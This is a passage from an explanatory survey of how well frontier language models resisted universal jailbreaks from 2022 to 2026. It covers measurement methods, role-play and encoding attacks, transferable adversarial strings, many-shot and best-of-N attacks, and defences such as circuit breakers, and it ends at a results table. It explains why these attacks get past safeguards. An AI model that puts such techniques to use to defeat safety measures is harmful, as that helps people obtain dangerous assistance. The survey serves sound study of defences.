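# Resistance to universal jailbreaks across frontier AI models since 2022

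## What is a universal jailbreak, and how is resistance to one measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain chemistry, write software and plan projects, and people could use some of that help to cause harm. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are meant to keep a model from helping with things like chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Resistance, or robustness, is how well the safeguards work when someone is trying to defeat them.

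Jailbreaks vary in how much they unlock. The mildest get a chatbot to produce a single bad answer, such as something toxic, but don't work on the next request. A narrow jailbreak works repeatedly but unlocks only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that gets the model to comply with most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biological weapons. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) likens it to a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information out of a model. Anthropic's statement *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) ranks universal jailbreaks as the most concerning kind and narrow ones as typically low to moderate in severity, because narrow ones limit what an attacker can do.

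Breadth matters because the worst harms usually take many steps. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, considers someone without scientific training who wants to make a weapon. That person has a long list of distinct questions and needs specific, detailed answers to the vast majority of them. The answers also have to be reliable, because a non-expert cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. For a hypothetical example, if a project needs thirty answers and an attack has an independent 80% chance of getting a good one each time, the chance of getting all thirty is about 1 in 800. The attacker can try again after a refusal, but won't know to try again after a confident mistake they cannot detect.

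This argument is weaker where a single answer can do damage. A draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which Anthropic published in July 2026, allows a higher rating for a narrow or unreliable technique if it yields, for example, a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. The search for universal jailbreaks is therefore a better guide to the risk of a long weapons project than to the risk of a single serious hack.

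### The layers of a deployed system

An attacker who uses a commercial model faces several safeguards at once. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a full set for a hypothetical developer, and real companies use many of the same safeguards.

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. The next layer is safety classifiers, separate systems that block content they flag as harmful. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer and can cut it off partway through. Some newer classifiers also use the model's internal signals. The company then reviews past traffic for patterns of misuse. The outermost layer is account measures, including identity checks, suspensions, bans and, in egregious cases, reports to the authorities. The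 developer in Clymer and colleagues' example also pays for reported jailbreaks and retrains its models against them every 24 hours.

Review and bans make it harder for an attacker to keep asking, which helps when the attacker needs many failed attempts to develop a technique and many successful ones to use it. They cannot take back an answer the model has already given.

Hardly any test covers the whole stack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so their results mostly concern refusal training. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests open-weight models without classifiers but tests proprietary ones through their makers' own services, where any active classifiers also affect the results. The index may therefore be comparing bare models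 with whole systems. Bounty programmes and expert red teaming (in which testers attack a system with its developer's permission) usually test refusal training and classifiers together.

Bans need a separate test, because testers whose accounts keep getting closed spend their time opening new ones, which makes the results erratic. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the accounts open, telling testers when they would have lost one, and adding a time penalty. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the aim as combining such partial results into one estimate of how much the safeguards slow down bad actors. Most published jailbreak figures are calculated without this step, so they leave out part of the difficulty a real attacker would face.

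### The measures, and what each one misses

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack gets real help from the model. Gray Swan, a security company, reports it in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* as the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In the November 2026 results, that chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon was 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse.

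The number of attempts greatly affects an attack's measured success rate. If a request has a probability p of getting through on one try, the probability that at least one of K independent tries gets through is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point to a published comparison that gave one attack method 392 tries per request and its rival a single try. With 392 tries, a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance overall. They also sent harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B, fifty times each, with no jailbreak and with the model set to vary its replies. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different system for judging success.

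An automated judge usually decides whether a response counts as real assistance, and its errors affect the score. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both truly fail on half of all requests. Even if the judge is 80% accurate on each system, their measured failure rates can be 60% and 46% if it leans towards "harmful" on one system's answers and "harmless" on the other's. The test requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activities in a well-known study clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

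A more basic problem for measuring resistance to universal jailbreaks is that the success rate is an average. If twenty attacks are each tried on the same twenty requests and 5% of the attempts succeed, each attack may have worked on exactly one request, or one attack may have worked on all twenty and the others on none. In the second case the model has a universal jailbreak, but the average is the same as in the first.

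Expert effort, the working time a skilled tester needs to find a universal jailbreak, is a more direct measure of resistance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. On biological misuse, the testers needed ten minutes for one and over seven hours for the other. Davies, whose team does this work, calls time a "pretty rough metric". The ten-minute jailbreak used an attack that was already public, so the comparison partly reflects whether each developer had dealt with known attacks. Times also depend on the testers' experience, since a team that has learned from earlier models will report shorter times for an unchanged system. Clymer and colleagues propose plotting how many requests each tester has fulfilled after a given number of hours. The plot would show whether a system's safeguards fail for all requests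 at once or for one request at a time.

Cost to jailbreak is the average amount spent per universal jailbreak found. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated it in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI. They collected 67 techniques that combine into more than a hundred million distinct attacks, drew 1,000 of these at random, and screened them in stages, on 8 requests per domain, then 24, then 72, dropping the failures at each stage. Where the search found no universal jailbreak, they calculated a statistical lower bound on the cost. Anyone with the same tools could repeat this, which makes it a better measure in that respect than the hours one talented person needs. But the pool contains only static attacks, which do not change in response to the model. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which do, because of the expense, and they acknowledge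 that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Their figures also assume that the attacker already has their software. The cost is therefore useful for comparing models, but it is a poor estimate of what a determined attacker would spend.

Bounty programmes pay outsiders to break a system. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which they tested with ten forbidden questions. A win proves that the system can be broken. If nobody wins, the result shows that the system withstood the effort those people were willing to make for that prize. That effort is hard to measure. The estimate for Sharma and colleagues' programme, based on usage logs and participants' own reports, has a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

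The remaining measure is the refusal rate on a fixed set of attacks, which is inexpensive and allows the same test on dozens of models. A model that refused everything would get the top score, so Artificial Analysis combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. Maple and colleagues instead compare each system's responses to the same harmful prompts with and without a jailbreak. Adding the jailbreak raised unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% on average, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses. Maple and colleagues caution that these models may be reacting to the look of a jailbreak and not to the harmful content inside it.

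A model can score well on a fixed set of known attacks and still have a universal jailbreak. In an invented example, a developer's model refuses 120 of 200 known attacks. The developer trains the next version on more examples of the same kinds, and it refuses 196. This is real progress, since someone who copies an old attack from a forum will now almost always fail. A week later, a tester finds a framing unlike any of the 200 that works on 45 of 50 questions about dangerous pathogens, though the model still scores 98% on the fixed set. Something similar happened with the classifiers that Anthropic introduced in 2025. They had cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in the company's tests, but further adversarial testing found two broad categories of attack that still got through.

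### How universal is "universal"?

Testers also use different thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adds a category just below universal jailbreaks, the "high-risk vulnerability".

| Source | Share of requests | Quality of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A range of malicious requests | Accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards |
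| Timm and colleagues (FAR.AI) | Over 75% in at least one of five domains | Compliant, relevant and containing at least half of the listed harmful content; accuracy not checked |
| Sharma and colleagues (bounty) | All ten questions | At least half the detail of an unrestricted model |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* (high-risk vulnerability) | More than five of eight questions | At least half the score of a model without safeguards |
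| Clymer and colleagues | Any question | The same as unrestricted access |

The Institute's and FAR.AI's definitions can give different results when a jailbreak makes the model less capable. Anthropic found that some attacks lowered a model's score on a test of PhD-level science from 74% to as little as 32%. Such an attack could produce detailed and relevant but wrong instructions for three quarters of the requests, which would pass FAR.AI's test but fail the Institute's. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they do not assess accuracy, but cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable. If that is right, the difference between the two definitions will matter less over time. FAR.AI's automated graders also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human labellers identified, so its counts are probably too low.

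A bigger difference is how hard the two groups search. By December 2025 the Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues found none in the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI. Those models were newer, but the Institute's experts can also invent an attack for the system they are testing, which FAR.AI's search cannot do. The two results therefore don't establish that the problem went away in seven months.

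### Two readings of the record

The measurements since 2022 bear on a disagreement about where resistance comes from. On the convergence view, resistance improves as models become better aligned, meaning that their own aims and behaviour more closely match what their developers intend. Davies recalls people expecting that slightly smarter models would understand the situation well enough not to give harmful help. On the persistent lag view, developers build defences separately from the model's own character, and attackers keep finding ways past them. Davies leans towards this view, reporting that each time defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks.

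If convergence is right, jailbreaks should become harder to find in models from companies that spend little on safeguards, in models running with their classifiers switched off, and for kinds of harm that no classifier covers. These gains should last when new attacks appear. The models that behave best when nobody is attacking them should also be the hardest to jailbreak.

If defences persistently lag behind attacks, resistance should improve most where a company has invested in it, while other requests to the same model remain easy to jailbreak. Scores on fixed test sets should rise even as testers with new techniques keep succeeding. A model's good behaviour in ordinary use should be only weak evidence of how well it resists attack.

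Both readings could also be partly wrong. If a defence that a company added separately lasts, convergence is wrong about the cause and persistent lag is wrong about the outcome. An unclaimed bounty can't settle the matter because it is consistent with both readings. Tests that change one thing at a time are more informative. They could compare the same model on biological and on other harmful requests, the same model with and without classifiers, or the same defence against last year's attacks and this year's.

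## How easily did the models of 2022 to 2024 break?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users began getting around its refusals almost at once. *Incident 420*, which the AI Incident Database dates to the same day, describes people bypassing the filters with relative ease, sometimes by giving the chatbot a persona. In December an engineering student posted a prompt on Reddit that asked ChatGPT to play a character without its usual restrictions. The prompt took about an hour to write, according to Business Insider. The post rose to the top of the forum, and other users copied and built on the trick, according to a press report archived in the AI Incident Database.

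Many of these people weren't seeking dangerous content. The student told Business Insider that ChatGPT's restrictions also seemed to block content that "probably shouldn't have been restricted". Alex Albert, who ran a website for sharing jailbreaks, got ChatGPT to give him directions for building weapons, but Fortune (2023) reported that he also used jailbreaks to get better imitations of Ernest Hemingway. Anyone could reuse such a prompt by copying it. It is unclear from these stories how many different requests a single prompt unlocked.

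### Why refusal training failed

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) measured how easily models broke and proposed two causes. It called the first "competing objectives". A chatbot is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying instructions or producing an unlikely continuation. The conflict comes partly from how models are trained. A standard method rewards the model for good answers but penalises it for drifting too far from the original text predictor, so safety never gets absolute priority.

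The second cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns a wide range of abilities from its initial training on text, but its refusal training covers far fewer situations. If a harmful request is written in an unusual form, such as an encoding, the model may understand it but not have learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design attacks. They tested 30 methods, including a control that sent the request unchanged, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The 32 harmful requests came from the two companies' red teaming, so the developers could already have trained against them. They labelled every response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or an unclear case. They then tried the three best attacks on 317 requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks.

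| Attack | GPT-4, 32 requests | Claude v1.3, 32 requests | GPT-4, 317 requests | Claude v1.3, 317 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| A popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| A combination of several techniques | 94% | 81% | 93% | 87% |
| At least one of the attacks tried | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% |

The third row matters most because it shows one reusable technique working on the great majority of requests. Judged only on breadth, the technique would pass FAR.AI's later threshold of 75% for a universal jailbreak. Wei and colleagues remarked that the answers often looked informative, but did not grade them for accuracy.

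The two models also refused nearly all disallowed requests when nobody was attacking them. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to such requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Good behaviour in ordinary use was therefore a very weak predictor of resistance to attack in 2023, which fits the persistent lag view better than the convergence view.

Role-play attacks had a zero success rate against Claude, but attacks in other formats still worked. There is evidence that Anthropic had specifically trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Claude even refused a harmless request when it came inside one of these role-play prompts, so it had apparently learned to recognise the format.

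Greater capability made GPT-4 more resistant than GPT-3.5 Turbo to the role-play prompt but more vulnerable to encoded requests. The role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of those to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand encoded requests and gave a harmful answer to 3% of them, whereas GPT-4 could read them and gave a harmful answer to 34%. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They allowed that deeper changes to training, such as teaching human values from the start, might reduce the conflict between objectives.

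Their evidence for the two causes is indirect, since they could not inspect how the companies had trained their models. They did test some components of the attacks. When they reversed the instructions in one attack based on competing objectives, its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25% to zero, so the attack's success depended on those instructions. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalisation, using combinations of techniques. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and considers the reasons for failure insufficiently understood.

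### Attacks that carried over from open models to closed ones

Until mid-2023, people found most jailbreaks by hand. That July, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a program could find them using only open-weight models, and that these jailbreaks also worked on commercial models whose internals the attacker had never seen. The jailbreaks were strings of text, which the researchers tested with 388 harmful requests.

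| Model | No attack | One string | At least one of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

People usually quote the figures in the last column, where the attacker gets several chances per request. For PaLM 2, the researchers also counted a success if any of eight replies was harmful. The single string in the table never worked on more than half of the requests, so the paper's title uses "universal" in a weaker sense than testers do today.

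The newer models did better, and Zou, Wang and colleagues asked whether alignment was making models more robust, but they had two reasons for caution. Vicuna, one of the open models they used, had learned from ChatGPT's responses, so strings that worked on it may have suited OpenAI's models especially well. A content filter in Claude's chat interface may also have stopped some attacks before they reached the model. The researchers did get harmful content out of Claude 2 by making some manual changes to the conversation. The 2.1% therefore shows that Claude 2 resisted these particular strings, but is weak evidence about its resistance in general.

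Later work cast doubt on how reliable the transfer was. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) reproduced the result on GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. Strings often failed to transfer even between two sizes of the same open-weight model.

### The UK government's first tests

Results from a government tester were a useful check on academic research, because academics choose their own targets and have some incentive to report dramatic failures. In February 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, reported that basic prompting had broken a model's safeguards immediately. More sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours, and fairly unskilled people could carry them out. In some cases the testers needed no jailbreak, because the safeguards did not respond to a harmful request.

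The institute ran a larger exercise that April and published it in May as *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It assessed five anonymised models from major laboratories and gave jailbreak results for four. The harmful questions came from a public test set, HarmBench, and a private set about information that people are unlikely to need for harmless purposes. For each model, the testers developed one attack, adjusted it on a small group of questions and tested it on others. An automated grader judged whether the model had complied, and human experts also did some of the grading.

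Without an attack, the models complied with 8% to 28% of the private questions, according to the newsletter Data Phoenix. A single attempt with the attack raised this to 56% to 100%. When the testers tried each question five times, all four models complied at least once with almost every question. Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* reported a range of 98% to 100%, while Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported 90% to 100%.

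Some of that near-perfect success came from the extra attempts. Even so, a single fairly simple attack broke each model and worked on questions that had not been used to develop it, which is close to what testers now mean by a universal jailbreak. The institute also tested whether the attacks made the models less accurate. It could not check whether the harmful answers were correct, so it applied the attacks to harmless questions on similar subjects and found no substantial drop in accuracy. The harmful answers were therefore probably about as reliable as the models' ordinary ones. The institute did not name the models, so its results can't be used to compare companies' approaches to alignment.

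### The defences of 2024

Researchers responded in 2024 by trying several ways to build resistance into the model itself. One was adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while training it and teach it to refuse the attacks that succeed. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which also presented the public test set, introduced a version called R2D2 and reported that the trained model remained useful for ordinary tasks.

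A retest a few months later found that R2D2's protection depended on the kind of attack. The kind of automated attack it had trained against succeeded 7.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% against a similar model that had only refusal training. But two other kinds of attack succeeded against R2D2 59.9% and 68.7% of the time. Adversarial training still helped overall, lowering the average success rate across all the tests from 76.7% to 31.7%.

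In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) instead attributed the problem to models' tendency to give the same authority to text from an application's developer, a user and a web page. This let an attacker's text override the developer's rules. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on artificial conversations in which instructions of different rank conflicted, teaching it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse.

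Wallace and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data, and resistance to known jailbreaks still rose by more than 30%. This is some of the better early evidence for convergence, since training a model on a general principle, a ranking of instructions, improved its resistance to attacks it hadn't been trained against. But that principle is much narrower than a model's values, and the tests used existing jailbreaks. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, and the researchers expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. Two years later, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, as a problem in nearly every setting where companies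 use these models.

The most ambitious claims concerned circuit breakers, a training method that Zou, Phan and colleagues presented in June 2024 in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. The method aims to make the model unable to continue once it starts producing harmful content, whatever the attack. It works on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that encode what the model is processing. Let r be a representation in the original model and r′ the corresponding one in the modified model. On harmful text, training reduces max(0, cos(r, r′)), which reaches zero when the two are at right angles, so the modified model can no longer use the original representations to produce a harmful answer. On harmless text, training reduces the distance ‖r − r′‖, which preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

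Average harmful compliance across ten tests, nine of them attacks, fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for a model from Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3 8B. A version called Cygnet, which added other controls on the model's representations, had a harmful compliance rate of zero on nine of the ten tests. The researchers limited their claim to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one reply.

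Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported 100% success against circuit-breaker models with an attack that alters the numbers representing the input. The original paper had reported 9.6% on Llama 3 for an attack of this type, so its test had been too weak. However, the attack requires direct access to the model's internals, so Schwinn's result is weak evidence about the danger from ordinary chatbot users.

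In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced red teamers a normal chat window and up to 30 minutes per attempt. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests. They succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against Cygnet. Against the three other defences, which Li and colleagues also tested with six automated attacks, the humans' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the automated attacks combined. More than 90% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one turn.

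The humans also had more success against Cygnet than against the basic circuit-breaker model, although Cygnet had better published scores against automated attacks.

Li and colleagues' testers attacked each request separately, so their success rate does not measure universal jailbreaks. A successful attack on Cygnet took 16.5 minutes on average. At that pace, a project needing thirty answers would take over eight hours of skilled work even if every attempt succeeded. The defences may therefore have slowed attackers down, which the success rate does not show. Some tactics worked against all four defences, which suggests that the defences shared weaknesses.

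Li and colleagues also tested machine unlearning, which is intended to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. Over 240 hours of work, the testers recovered biological information that the developers had meant to erase, and beat the combined automated attacks by 25.6 percentage points. They found unlearning harder to break than the other defences, possibly because they had no training in biosecurity.

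### Which attacks stopped working

Individual attacks from this period became less effective on newer models. By 2024, a standard collection of human-written jailbreaks worked on only 8.3% of requests to Llama 3 8B with its ordinary refusal training, slightly below the 12.4% success rate of asking plainly. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, counting only complete answers as successes, and found that the methods worked less well on the newer models.

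Attack strings found by automated search also became much less effective against models they were not developed on. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), strings developed on a small open-weight model succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These strings were prompt injections, so the results are only indirect evidence about harmful requests that a user makes openly.

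The broader kinds of attack kept working for longer. The same Llama 3 model that resisted old human-written jailbreaks complied with 84.9% of requests when the attacker could control part of the model's side of the conversation. Combinations of techniques, unfamiliar formats and multi-turn conversations all still worked against at least some of the defences of 2024, and models that accept longer prompts also became vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking. A developer can train a model against a particular prompt once it is public, but each of these kinds of attack has too many variants to collect in advance.

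## Why do some attacks grow stronger with longer context and more attempts?

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once, including the request, any attached documents and the conversation so far. Developers measure it in tokens, which are pieces of text slightly shorter than a word on average. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). The research group Epoch AI found that the longest windows have grown about thirtyfold a year since mid-2023. Claude 2 had a window of 100,000 tokens in July 2023, Gemini 1.5 Pro had two million in May 2024, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had ten million in April 2025.

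The main commercial models have since settled on context windows of around a million tokens. *Context window and pricing comparison* gives figures close to that for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro in September 2026. Long prompts have also become cheaper. In March 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted with surprise that Anthropic charged no extra for filling Claude Opus 4.6's million-token window.

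A long context window lets people teach a model by example. Someone can paste in fifty customer emails, each labeled with the department that should handle it, and the model will then sort the fifty-first without retraining, because it picks up the pattern from the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) traces its first demonstration to OpenAI's GPT-3. It usually works better with more examples, and it also works when the examples show a model behaving badly.

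### Many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024), the full paper behind Anthropic's post, tested the attack with up to 256 examples on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. The table shows the share of harmful requests Claude 2.0 answered in each of four categories.

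| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

With eight examples, the attack almost never worked. Its success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which ran to almost 70,000 tokens. Prompts that long would not fit in a 4,000-token context window, so developers created this weakness when they lengthened context windows to make their products more useful.

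The test for the other four models was much milder and consisted of yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answers. A separate part of the team also tried the attack on 200 requests from HarmBench, the public test set. With Claude 2.0, many-shot jailbreaking with 128 examples succeeded on 31% of these requests, while earlier attacks that need no access to a model's internals had succeeded on at most 2%.

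In some tests the attack still worked when the examples and the final request came from different categories of harm. Anil and colleagues therefore suggested that a long enough prompt could serve as a universal jailbreak. They did not demonstrate one by today's standards, because their main tests checked only whether the model refused, not whether its answers were accurate. The basic attack also required API access, because ordinary chat websites did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

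### The power law

The success rate rose in a regular way, which Anil and colleagues described with a formula:

−E[log P(harmful response | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful response. E is the average over many requests, and log is the natural logarithm. The minus sign makes the left-hand side positive, and a lower value means the harmful response is more likely. C sets how high the curve starts, α sets how steeply it falls as the attacker adds examples, and K is the level it approaches with unlimited examples.

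This is called a power law because n is raised to a fixed power. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and each doubling of n lowers the left-hand side by the same proportion. Because the curve uses probabilities instead of counts of successes, researchers can see an attack getting stronger while it still almost never works, and can estimate how long a prompt would have to be before the attack became a practical problem.

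Anil and colleagues compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that α tended to be larger for larger models, meaning that they learned faster from examples and needed fewer of them before complying. This is a problem for at least the simplest form of the convergence view. If smarter models resisted misuse because they understood the situation better, the larger models should have been harder to jailbreak, since all the models were given the same type of training.

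Harmless tasks, such as trivia and commonsense questions, produced the same kind of curve. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the mechanism behind ordinary in-context learning. The researchers also showed how a power law could arise in a simplified model, where one component averages information from all n examples. The random variation in that average shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the chance of success approaches its limit along a power law with an exponent of 1. They did not test whether real models do anything similar, leaving that to future work.

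### Why more safety training only delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues measured how the curve changed during two standard kinds of safety training, one in which the model imitates good responses and one in which it earns rewards for them. Both raised the curve's starting point, C, which made the model less likely to give a harmful response to a short prompt, but neither reduced the slope, α.

Training aimed at the attack itself had the same result. The researchers trained models to respond harmlessly to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples, then tested them with up to thirty. C rose again and α hardly changed. Anthropic said this training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

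*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) offers a possible explanation based on attacks that use images as well as text. It treats safety training as giving the model a strong initial expectation that the assistant will behave safely, and each harmful example as evidence against that expectation. On this account, further training strengthens the initial expectation but leaves the weight of each example about the same, so enough examples will eventually outweigh any fixed expectation. To weaken the effect of each added example, a developer would have to make the model learn less from harmful examples, ideally without making it worse at learning from harmless ones, such as customer emails. Anil and colleagues expected this to be difficult if both kinds of learning rely on the same mechanism.

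If safety training multiplies C by r, an attacker needs r^(1/α) times as many examples to get back to the old probability. Suppose that α is 0.5, K is zero and the attacker needs 64 examples before the training. Doubling C quadruples that number to 256. If each example takes 300 tokens, the prompt grows from about 19,000 tokens to about 77,000, which is too long for a model with a 32,000-token context window but still fits in a million-token window.

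Now suppose the training had halved α to 0.25 and left C unchanged. The attacker would need 4,096 examples, or about 1.2 million tokens, which is too long even for the million-token window. If α fell to zero, adding examples would not help the attacker.

Anil and colleagues accepted that raising C, the starting point, might be enough for a model with a limited context window. But they found that combining many-shot jailbreaking with another type of attack could lower C again, undoing some of the benefit. They did not rule out that a different kind of training could reduce the slope.

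### Screening and altering the prompt

Anthropic had more success with methods that classify or modify a prompt before the model processes it. In the paper's test, a many-shot prompt with 205 examples succeeded 61% of the time. Adding a written warning before and after the prompt reduced this rate to 2%. Starting the prompt with twenty examples of the model refusing harmful questions reduced it only to 54%.

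The 2% figure is impressive for such a simple measure, but the test used a static attack. An attacker who knew about the warning might have found a way to weaken it. Anil and colleagues said that future work should measure how much the warning affects the model's usefulness.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) presents a newer defence, which adds a single example of safe behaviour at the end of the prompt. It substantially reduced the success of many-shot attacks on both open-weight and commercial models, with little loss of usefulness. In Anil and colleagues' test, adding twenty refusals at the start of the prompt did much less. The position of safe examples may therefore matter more than their number, although the two studies used different models.

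Separate screening systems can also become less reliable as prompts get longer. *LongGuard* (2026) tested fifteen safety classifiers on unsafe content surrounded by increasing amounts of harmless text. WildGuard caught 86% of the unsafe content at about 250 tokens but only 0.1% at 32,000. The detection rate of another classifier, based on an open-weight OpenAI model, fell from 84% to 69%. This large difference suggests that a classifier's ability to catch harmful content in a long prompt depends partly on how developers build it. The private classifiers that protect the leading commercial models may do better or worse than either.

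### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker with a large budget can also send many prompts instead of a single long one. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed when repeated. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is again 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. About 3,000 attempts would raise this to 95%. Software can send that many requests automatically, so a safeguard that blocks 99.9% of attempts may still be weak if nothing limits the number of attempts.

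Real attempts don't follow this formula exactly. Repeating a request adds very little to the chance of success if the developer has set the model to always choose its most likely next word. An attacker who learns from each refusal can raise p, and a company that notices hundreds of blocked requests can close the account.

Requests also differ in difficulty, so *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own unknown probability of success instead of using one p for all of them. Suppose half of the requests have a 0.2% chance per attempt and the other half have no chance. The average is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 attempts on each request, the attacker will have succeeded on about 43% of them, compared with 63% if every request had a 0.1% chance. Further attempts cannot raise the total above half.

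More attempts also produce more judging errors, because a judge that occasionally mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one has more chances to do so. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports the results of sending the same requests repeatedly without changing them. The success rate was 100% when the researchers only checked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model evaluated the answers, and 42% when the researchers read the answers informally themselves. Even at 42%, one refusal is poor evidence that a model will keep refusing.

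### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested how well an attack works when it sends many slightly varied versions of a harmful request until one gets through. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, allowed up to 10,000 attempts on each, and read every apparent success themselves to exclude any the judge had wrongly counted.

| Model | 10,000 attempts per request |
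|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 52% |
| Cygnet | 67% |

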